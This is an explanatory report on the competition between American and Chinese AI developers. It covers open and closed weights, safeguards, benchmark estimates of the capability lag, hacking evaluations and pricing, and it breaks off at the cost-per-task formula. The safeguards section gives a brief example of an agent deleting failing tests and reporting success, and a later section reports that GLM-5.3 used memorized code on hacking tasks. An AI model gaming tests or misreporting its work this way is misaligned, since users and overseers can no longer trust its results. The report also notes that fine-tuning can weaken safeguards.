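# Competition between American and Chinese AI developers: price, capability, safety and release decisions

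## Two groups of developers and two ways to release a model

Most of the world's leading large language models come from companies in the United States and China. A large language model is an AI system trained on huge amounts of text to produce text of its own. It can answer questions as a chatbot, and it is increasingly used as an agent that writes software or carries out other long tasks with little supervision. The best-known American developers are OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Their main Chinese rivals are DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up that grew out of a hedge fund; Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up that makes Kimi; Z.ai, also called Zhipu, which came out of Tsinghua University and makes GLM; and Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud-computing group that makes Qwen.

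The American companies sell access to their strongest models, which they keep on computers they control, while the Chinese companies publish most of theirs for anyone to download. The Chinese models also cost much less and trail the best American ones by some months. People often treat these differences as one because they occur together, so arguments about open models become arguments about China.

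### Weights, and what a user can do with them

A trained language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers, which then determine what the model writes in response to any input. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. A closed model is available only through its developer's service or a licensed host. Customers send text to the company's computers and receive text back, without getting a copy of the model.

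Chinese companies usually call their releases "open source". In AI the phrase mostly means open weights, as People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges. Lim and Wen (2026), in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, reserve "open source" for models whose developers also release the code and training data. Such releases are uncommon, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025). So people with the weights can test a model as often as they like, but they usually cannot look up which texts it was trained on.

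Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own servers, so a bank or a hospital need not send its records to anyone else. They can also fine-tune the model by training it further on their own examples. People's Daily Online reports that the display maker BOE built a model for its factories on top of Chinese open-weight models. A model for Southeast Asian languages, released in Singapore, is built on Alibaba's Qwen.

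Downloading a model is easier than running it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each and about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Almost no single consumer machine can run a model that size, so individuals who want to use the largest open-weight models generally have to rent them from a company that hosts them. Developers also publish much smaller versions, some of which run on a phone.

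A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of the copies people download. In September 2026 DeepSeek (2026) announced that its new V4.1-Flash had overtaken its flagship V4-Pro, and that it would redirect every request for the old model to the new one. It could do this on its own service, but it could not replace the copies of V4-Pro that people had already downloaded, and it could not have withdrawn them even if it had found a dangerous fault. The developer also stops being the only seller of the model, because other companies can host it, and it reveals some of its methods. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, gives this last point as a main reason why American companies withhold their weights, since their advantage lies partly in training know-how and choice of data, which withholding the weights helps to keep secret.

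### Safeguards, misuse and alignment

A model can have two kinds of safeguards. Model-level safeguards are part of the model itself, and the usual example is a trained habit of refusing harmful requests. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) reports that Moonshot pursued the same goal differently, by removing hacking data before it released the weights. System-level safeguards are run around the model by its host, and include filters that screen requests and answers, monitoring for suspicious patterns of use, and bans on abusive accounts.

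A closed model can have both kinds of safeguards. When a developer publishes weights, only the model-level safeguards come with them, and a user with enough skill and computing power can weaken even those by fine-tuning. Whoever runs the copy decides whether to use filters or monitoring. DeepSeek and Moonshot also sell access to their models through their own services, where they can screen requests and ban users much as OpenAI can.

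These safeguards have to address two dangers, misuse and misalignment. Misuse is harm done by a person who uses a model for a harmful purpose. For example, a criminal might have a model turn a known software flaw into a working attack, then use it to break into a company. In such cases the model may be doing exactly what its user wants. Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues the goals and limits its developers and users intend, including when unobserved. Misalignment is a failure of alignment, and it can happen when nobody means any harm. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to repair a program until it passes its tests, and the agent might delete the failing tests and report success.

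Before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it planned to harden the model to limit its capacity for attack while preserving its value for defense, according to *智谱发布 GLM-5.3* (杨, 2026). This is a precaution against misuse and does not ensure that the model will be honest about deleted tests.

### Country and openness are separate

American companies also publish weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which in December 2025 was the top-ranked American open-weight model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. Google publishes the Gemma family. Meta published its Llama models, which many Chinese developers initially built on. But Luong cites reports from 2025 that Meta might keep a later flagship model closed.

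The United States even had more open models than China by simple count. Luong uses data from the research group Epoch AI, in which the number of Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while the American number rose from 213 to 622. The Chinese government claimed the lead in July 2025 with a count of 1,509. Luong warns that such totals depend heavily on method, because some trackers count every fine-tuned variant as a new model. The contrast within each country is more reliable. Closed American models have always outnumbered open American ones, whereas in China open models overtook closed ones in 2023.

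Chinese companies have not always been open either. The head of Baidu, the search company, was one of China's strongest advocates of closed models until June 2025, when Baidu released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moonshot and Z.ai moved from a mixed strategy to a more open one. In July 2026, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 but had only promised to release its weights, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026).

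A single model can combine American and Chinese work. DeepSeek used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, to pass the reasoning style of its R1 model to smaller models. Some of these were versions of Meta's Llama, so they began with American weights and were then trained further by a Chinese company.

Openness is also a matter of degree, since a license can restrict what people do with a model they download. Licenses generally became less restrictive in 2025. DeepSeek had limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use of its V3 model in December 2024, but a month later it released R1 under the MIT License, which permits nearly everything. It later released V4.1-Flash under the same license. Z.ai, by contrast, used the MIT License for GLM-4.5 but wrote its own, more restrictive license for GLM-5.3. As IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026)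 explains, an organization with annual revenue above $10 billion must undergo a security review before it offers the model to others as a service.

### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

One reason is a shortage of chips. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training AI, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. A company with few chips struggles to serve customers around the world from its own data centers, but if it publishes a model's weights, others can run the model on their own computers. This explanation fits DeepSeek and Z.ai, which have no large cloud business and, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, appear to rely on collaboration with other companies for infrastructure. It fits Alibaba less well, because Alibaba is China's leading cloud provider.

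A shortage of computing power has shaped how Chinese developers design their models. They favor a design known as mixture of experts, which divides a model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time. Such models cost less to run, which makes them more attractive to download. The shortage had not ended by December 2026. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that the founder of MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, gave the company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 that month and blamed limited computing power.

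Jin and colleagues looked for a link between the American restrictions and the turn to openness. They counted "forks" of projects related to language models. A fork is a copy of a public software project that a programmer makes in order to change it. Around major US policy events, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The gap was widest around the export controls that directly restricted access to advanced chips. This is suggestive evidence about what programmers did, but it does little to explain why a given company published a given model. Jin and colleagues note that both governments had encouraged open-source AI before the controls tightened. Luong also leaves open whether China's approach reflects preference or necessity.

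Publishing a model also wins users and unpaid contributors abroad. A little-known company that releases a good model gains a reputation, which attracts recruits and investors. Outsiders then improve the model. Jin and colleagues compared official releases with versions that others had fine-tuned from them. In every size class, the best fine-tuned versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals, by the widest margin among small models. Chinese developers can build on one another's improvements in the same way, which saves them part of the cost of training from scratch. Once several rivals have published their models, it becomes harder for a company to keep its own closed. Meinhardt and colleagues connect Baidu's change of course with that pressure.

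State policy also encourages open release. The national AI plan of 2017 promoted open source, and the "AI Plus" program of August 2025 called for a thriving open-source ecosystem. President Xi Jinping repeated the commitment when he opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The government benefits from technology that foreign suppliers cannot cut off, and free models support its claim to share AI with poorer countries. Yet DeepSeek, the most famous case, seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support, and senior politicians took notice only after its V3 model had drawn attention. The state has mostly helped developers indirectly, through education, research funding and computing infrastructure.

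That support could weaken. In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed requiring developers to get approval before sharing frontier models, the most capable of their time, with other countries. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, think the alarm about the proposal is overblown because the draft provides for automatic approval of open-source technology. But they also report a worry that the draft creates a framework for later control.

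Whether the strategy pays is uncertain, because a company that gives away its main product has to earn money from something else. Alibaba can hope that Qwen users will rent its cloud. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no such business, and a permissive license lets any competitor sell access to their models. Meinhardt and colleagues concluded in December 2025 that the returns remained to be seen. People's Daily Online is confident that hosting, agent platforms and fine-tuning services can sustain these companies, but it cites no company's profits. Investors have shown some faith. MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its shares doubled on the first day, but it has yet to produce the earnings that investors expect.

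### From DeepSeek R1 to December 2026

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on January 20, 2025. Reasoning models work through a problem in written steps before answering, and R1 showed those steps to the user. DeepSeek had trained it on H800 chips, which Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had designed to comply with American export rules. Investors had assumed that progress would require ever more of the most expensive chips. A week after the release, Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in market value in US stock market history. R1 was not the best model for every purpose, but Meinhardt and colleagues judge that users liked it because it was free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many tasks.

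Specialists had followed DeepSeek for some time, but it surprised the wider American public, and "DeepSeek moment" became shorthand for similar surprises. The phrase returned in July 2026, when the launch of Kimi K3 contributed to a sharp fall in American and South Korean chip shares. By then, new models were replacing older ones within weeks. Liu (2026) reported in *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* that on July 31 DeepSeek was still promising the official version of V4-Pro. By September 10, it was phasing the model out.

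| Date | Release | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| April 29, 2025 | Alibaba releases Qwen3 | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| July 2025 | Moonshot releases Kimi K2 (July 11) and Z.ai releases GLM-4.5 (July 28) | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| By July 31, 2026 | DeepSeek offers V4-Pro as a preview | Liu |
| Before August 14, 2026 | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2, which shares its base model with GLM-5.3 | 杨 |
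| July 17, 2026 | Moonshot launches Kimi K3; the weights follow on July 27 | Lim and Wen; Xinhua |
| August 14, 2026 | Z.ai launches GLM-5.3; the weights follow on August 28 | 杨; IT之家 |
| September 10, 2026 | DeepSeek releases V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek |
| October 23, 2026 | Moonshot launches Kimi K3.1 Pro; the weights follow on November 5 | Constantin; 问舟 |

In early November 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models on Agent Arena, which evaluates agents by the outcomes of real users' sessions. The leading closed models were American. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and Epoch AI reported on November 17 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it on an index combining many tests. Google's frontier model was Gemini 4.

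## How far behind the Chinese models are

In 2026 most estimates put the best Chinese models between four and eight months behind the best American ones. This capability lag is the time between the release of a leading American model and the release of the first Chinese model that performs equally well on the same tests.

Most estimates of the gap come from three organizations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests American and Chinese models. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests leading models for dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into an index. Their estimates depend on which skills they test and which American models they count as leading.

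### Lags, scores and real work

Caixin Global (2026) reports that the top American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. That figure measures the gap in scores, not how long the Chinese developers would need to catch up. A small gap can take a year to close if the leaders are improving slowly, but it may be a few weeks' progress if they are improving fast.

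A small gap can also mean that a test is too easy. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 high school mathematics competition problems. V4-Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, a difference of about one problem. Even a much stronger model than GPT-5.5 could not have widened the gap, because GPT-5.5 had already solved every problem.

A lag also doesn't measure the quality of real work, because most tests consist of tasks that a computer can mark. In PortBench, a test that CAISI built and keeps private, a model has to rewrite a small program in another programming language, and its score is the share of hidden checks that the new version passes. A version that passes every check may still be slow or hard to maintain, so two models with the same score can be worth different amounts to a customer.

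### Putting many tests on one scale

To estimate a lag in general ability, CAISI has to merge tests of very different kinds. It uses an approach based on item response theory, a method from psychology for scoring exams. Each model is treated like a student and each task like an exam question. The model has an ability θ, the task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

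p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole record of successes and failures, which for its V4-Pro report covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Because the method accounts for each task's difficulty, it can place models on one scale even if some of them skipped some tests.

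The results are easiest to read as odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In this formula the odds are e^(θ − δ). When one divides the odds of one model by those of another, the task's difficulty cancels out, so the ratio is the same for every task. CAISI reports abilities on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds, which gives

odds ratio = 10^(difference in points / 400)

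V4-Pro scored about 800 points and GPT-5.5 about 1,260. The difference of 460 points gives 10^1.15, or about 14. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5 then has odds of about 14 to 1, so it solves the task about 93% of the time. The same ratio has a different effect on harder and easier tasks:

| V4-Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance of solving it |
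|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

People who use both models can disagree about the size of the gap partly because their tasks differ in difficulty. Someone with easy tasks will hardly notice the gap, while someone with hard tasks will find that one model usually succeeds and the other usually fails. CAISI gives each score a margin of 28 points either way, so the true ratio is probably between about 11 and 18.

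The ratio applies to single tasks, and average scores on a whole test usually differ by less. On a set of 285 hacking puzzles, for example, CAISI put V4-Pro at 32% and GPT-5.5 at 71%, an odds ratio of only about five. Both models solve some of the puzzles and neither can solve some others, which reduces the difference between their average scores.

CAISI's scores also show that the gap in points can change while the lag in months stays the same. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about two months old when CAISI tested V4-Pro, scored 999. V4-Pro scored about 200 points lower, an odds ratio of about three. GPT-5.5 came out that April and more than doubled the gap. The lag was eight months either way, because CAISI counted it from the release of GPT-5, the older American model whose performance V4-Pro matched.

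### Estimates of general ability

CAISI's report on V4-Pro, published on May 1, 2026, covered hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI concluded that V4-Pro was about eight months behind, and that the American lead had tended to be about that long. In a December 2025 report, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model of its time. It was worse than GPT-5 and the older Opus 4 at agentic hacking and software tasks, but better than Opus 4 at mathematics.

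The next estimate was shorter, at six months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated July 8, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. The drop from eight months may be partly due to a change in the tests. The report on V4-Pro included ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which V4-Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. CAISI left that test out of its overall score for GLM-5.2.

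On Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this gap approximates the one between China and the United States, but a closed Chinese model or a strong American open-weight model would affect the two gaps differently.

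The 8-point gap is larger than the measured lag of four months would suggest. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take about seven months. Both figures can be right if the leading models improved unusually fast in early 2026. A sudden jump by the leaders widens the gap in points immediately, but it lengthens the lag only if their rivals then take longer than before to match each new level.

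### Estimates of hacking ability

Governments have tested Chinese models most closely for their ability to break into computer systems. The results matter for security, but they are a poor guide to how well a model writes reports or answers medical questions.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the lag at four to seven months. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The paper used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. The tasks ranged in difficulty from the level of a technically minded beginner to that of an expert with over ten years' experience, and models had five attempts at each. At every level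 of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other kind of test was a simulated attack on a whole network. In the simulation called The Last Ones, a model starts with access to a company network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps in sequence. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking ability even at release.

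So the lag was greater on the long task, which suggests that Chinese models find it harder to sustain a plan over many steps than to apply a single skill. UK AISI treats this evidence as weaker because it has few such simulations. It also cannot tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks a particular hacking skill or has lost track of its plan.

CAISI reached a similar figure for GLM-5.2 with its own tests. On CAISI's separate scale for hacking, the model was level with Opus 4.6, which put it four months behind the frontier. It was six months behind in overall ability.

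Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the top American models on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The test uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. In a joint evaluation published on July 23, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, which scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The top American models averaged 76%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* (2026).

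ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, such as crashing the browser or reading memory that should be out of reach, so a score of 32% does not mean that a third of the attacks worked. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never achieved it, while the strongest American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

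The best American models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, while Kimi K3 averaged 17 and GLM-5.2 only 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it six and seven times. The simulation was easier than a real attack on a well-protected company because nobody was defending the network and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

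The joint evaluation compared scores but did not estimate the lag in months. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 provides a rough bound. It lists a score of 41% on ExploitBench for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April. Kimi K3 scored lower in July, so it had not yet matched the April model on this benchmark.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closer a month later. In an assessment published on September 17, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) of Anthropic. NIST estimated that the model was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

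Z.ai's own figures are consistent with that estimate. Baptista and Chen reported in August that the company scored GLM-5.3 at 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. CAISI had measured 57% for Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview, from April. GLM-5.3 was near the level Anthropic had reached four months before, although Z.ai and CAISI may have run the test differently. Z.ai also tested the models on attack-development tasks with a time limit. GLM-5.3 finished 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 finished 181 and 247. With the extra four hours, GLM-5.3 finished only 25 more tasks and Mythos 5 finished 66 more, which again suggests that the gap is wider on longer work.

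Tests from October 2026 support the finding that GLM-5.3 was a large advance. An evaluation published by Japan's AI Safety Institute on October 30 found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for any open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios, but in a different version of the test, so the two results can't be expressed as a ratio.

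Irregular's earlier records suggest a longer lag than NIST's. In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 followed a progression Irregular had already seen in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 eight months before Z.ai launched GLM-5.3. The comparison is loose because Irregular did not report that the two models performed equally well.

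| Source | Chinese or open-weight models | Skill | American model matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Best Chinese models | General | Varies | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4-Pro | General | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General | Varies | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
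| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, September 2026, as reported by AsiaOne | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | Not given | About 4 months |

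### Developers' own scores

Chinese developers usually report smaller gaps than the government institutes do. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its report, V4-Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it was eight months behind. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

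Moonshot published 35 test results for Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that the model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. By that count, Kimi K3 was roughly level with GPT-5.6 Sol. But counting wins ignores their size, and a developer can choose which tests to publish.

Some independent rankings were also favorable. In Arena's user rankings, Kimi K3 ranked above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at designing the visible part of websites and tied GPT-5.6 Sol on text overall, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). GLM-5.3 later scored 60 on an index of nine tests and ranked eighth among 181 comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*. Kimi K3's Arena results do not contradict its poor hacking scores, because Arena users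 judge whether they like an answer, and most do not ask for working browser attacks.

A model's training may also leave it weaker at hacking than at other things. The Decoder suggests that if Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly by distillation from Claude, the data would have contained few advanced attacks, because Anthropic's filters block such requests. Moonshot deliberately removed hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a hacking test would probably understate that model's general ability.

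### Do private tests favor American models?

CAISI's results differ from the developers' partly because CAISI used tests that the developers could not see in advance. V4-Pro was 7 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software problems, but 34 points behind on PortBench, one of the unseen tests.

Critics of CAISI call this choice of tests unfair. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) describes a popular thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News in which users called the report on V4-Pro a "hit piece" and objected to its private tests. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American companies to stay ahead, and outsiders cannot inspect the PortBench tasks to see whether they are fair. CAISI also gives each of its five fields equal weight, regardless of how many tests each contains. Of the nine tests it ran on V4-Pro, one covered abstract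 reasoning and three covered mathematics, so the model's poor result in abstract reasoning counted as much as its nearly perfect result in mathematics.

The main argument for private tests is that nobody can train a model on them. Public tasks and their solutions circulate online and can end up in training data, so a model may reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out. Irregular observed this in GLM-5.3 when it hid flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Memorized code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, in some by giving the model an early clue and in others only by confirming a flaw it had already found. Pogorelec notes that Irregular had seen the same behavior in closed models. Memorization can therefore inflate the public scores of American models too, and the 80% figure does not show that Chinese models benefit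 more.

CAISI also took steps that make deliberate bias less likely. It chose its tests before it had the results, so it could not drop those on which V4-Pro did well. It used the settings that DeepSeek recommended and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one public test to check that the model was running properly. For GLM-5.2, it used a prompt from Z.ai that raised the mathematics scores by 5 to 10%. ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests on which V4-Pro fell far behind, comes from an independent foundation.

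Even with these precautions, the tests may not represent the work that people want done. An agency can fix its tests in advance and still choose skills at which American models happen to be strong. CAISI also downloads the Chinese models to its own servers, but has to send its questions to American models through cloud services. Unless the terms of access prevent it, those questions could in principle reach an American developer, whereas they could not reach DeepSeek.

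Even so, private tests are better evidence of a general lag than results a developer selects for its own launch. UK AISI, which used different tasks, also found the Chinese models months behind. There is good evidence that the Chinese models are behind, but exactly how far depends on which skills are tested.

### Models that few people can use

The size of the lag also depends on which American models are included. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organizations. CAISI compared V4-Pro with publicly released models, but its report on GLM-5.2 included Mythos Preview. That model scored 57% on ExploitBench, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5.

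Whether to include such a model depends on the purpose of the estimate. A government that wants to know how soon a new ability will spread should count from the first model that had it, even if only a few organizations could use that model. A business choosing between products should count only models it can buy. If GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, the government would measure a lag of four months. The business would measure a shorter lag, or none if no American company had yet sold it a model as good.

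The institutes also tested the hacking ability of American models with their system-level safeguards turned off, to measure the most they could do. The public gets the same models with those safeguards on. For an ordinary customer, the gap between an American model and a downloaded Chinese one may therefore be much smaller than the difference in scores, and the Chinese model may be more useful for some forms of attack.

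Developers in both countries have models they have not yet released in any form. A lag measured from release dates leaves out the time between a model's development and its release. If American companies hold their models back longer than Chinese companies do, the true gap is larger than the published lag, and it is smaller if they hold them back for less time.

### Computing power and the lag

Chinese developers have much less computing power than their American rivals. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centers. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published by Epoch AI on November 6, 2026, estimates that the site has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, so that is not the obstacle, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia,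 and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

China's measured lag in capability is much shorter than its shortage of computing power might suggest. A developer with more computing power can train larger models and try more ideas before choosing one. If, for illustration, the largest data centers doubled their capacity every year, a site with 7% of the leader's capacity would be almost four years behind, which is many times the measured lag.

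Several things may explain the difference. Epoch AI compared only two sites, which does not show how much computing power each country has in total or how much any one developer used to train a model. Developers who follow also save effort because they can see which methods worked for the leaders and need not repeat every failed experiment. Distillation can save them more. Chinese companies have also learned to use their computing power more efficiently. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, so it did not have to pay for a new one, and it attributes all of the improvement to further training.

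The chip shortage may matter more once a model is in use. UK AISI let each model process up to 100 million tokens, or pieces of text, in every attempt at The Last Ones, and CAISI also controls how much text a model may use on a task. These limits make the comparison between models fair, but they leave out an advantage of having more chips. Outside the test, a company with more chips can let a model work for longer or run thousands of copies at once. Two countries with equally capable models could therefore get very different amounts of work out of them.

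## What the models cost and who uses them

Chinese models are usually cheaper than American ones, but how much cheaper depends on which cost one compares. The list price is what a company charges per million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The cost per task is the total a customer pays to get a piece of work done. The running cost is what an organization spends to operate a model it has downloaded.

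In November 2026, the top American models cost nine times as much per output token as Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In published comparisons of finished tasks, the American model has cost from 0.7 to 45 times as much as the Chinese one.

### List prices

A token can be a word, a number or a punctuation mark, according to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. Developers charge separately for input, which the model reads, and output, which it writes. Output usually costs three to five times as much. Most developers also give a large discount on cached input, which is text that their computers have already processed for an earlier request. The discount matters most for agents, which resend the whole history of their work at every step. The bill for a job is therefore

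cost = (input tokens × input price + cached tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price) / 1,000,000

Li's *US vs. China AI Models* (2026) collected most of the Chinese prices below from the developers' own pages on September 15. The cached price for GLM-5.3 comes from Cloudflare, an American host that otherwise charges the same as Z.ai. The American prices are newer and come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, OpenAI's rate card for business customers and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

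| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | Newsroom America |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | – | $15.00 | Li |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | Newsroom America |
| Qwen3.8-Max | $2.00 | – | $6.00 | Li |
| GLM-5.3 | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 | Li; Cloudflare |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (peak) | $1.32 | $0.044 | $3.96 | DeepSeek |
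| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (peak) | $0.30 | $0.006 | $1.20 | Li |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | OpenAI |

The price gap between the American and Chinese flagships has narrowed slightly since September, when the top American models were listed at $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic and OpenAI each cut their price to $40 in November, while the price of GLM-5.3 in the table is still $4.40.

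Chinese developers no longer have a price advantage among small models. In September, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cost $1.20 for output, the same as DeepSeek's peak rate for V4.1-Flash. Its successor, GPT-6 Luna, costs $0.50, less than even DeepSeek's off-peak rate of $0.60. Not every Chinese flagship is cheap, either. Kimi K3 costs 50% more than GPT-6.2 Sol.

In May 2026 DeepSeek listed V4-Pro at $3.48 per million output tokens. It later cut all its rates for the model by three quarters, which brought output down to $0.87. On August 16 it raised prices and began charging double during peak hours (DeepSeek, 2026). V4-Pro output now costs $1.98 off-peak and $3.96 at peak. Peak hours are 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time on weekdays, so an American office usually pays the lower rate during its working day.

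DeepSeek's V4-Pro remained on sale after September. DeepSeek had planned to redirect V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash but reversed the plan before it took effect, according to Yotta Labs (2026).

Z.ai has also raised its prices. In Z.ai's *Pricing*, output costs $2.20 for GLM-4.7 and $4.40 for the later GLM-5.1, the same as GLM-5.3.

### The cost of a finished task

A model with a low list price can still be expensive to use if it writes more tokens or fails more often. If a customer notices every failure and keeps trying until the work is right, the average cost is

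cost per finished task = cost per attempt / chance of success

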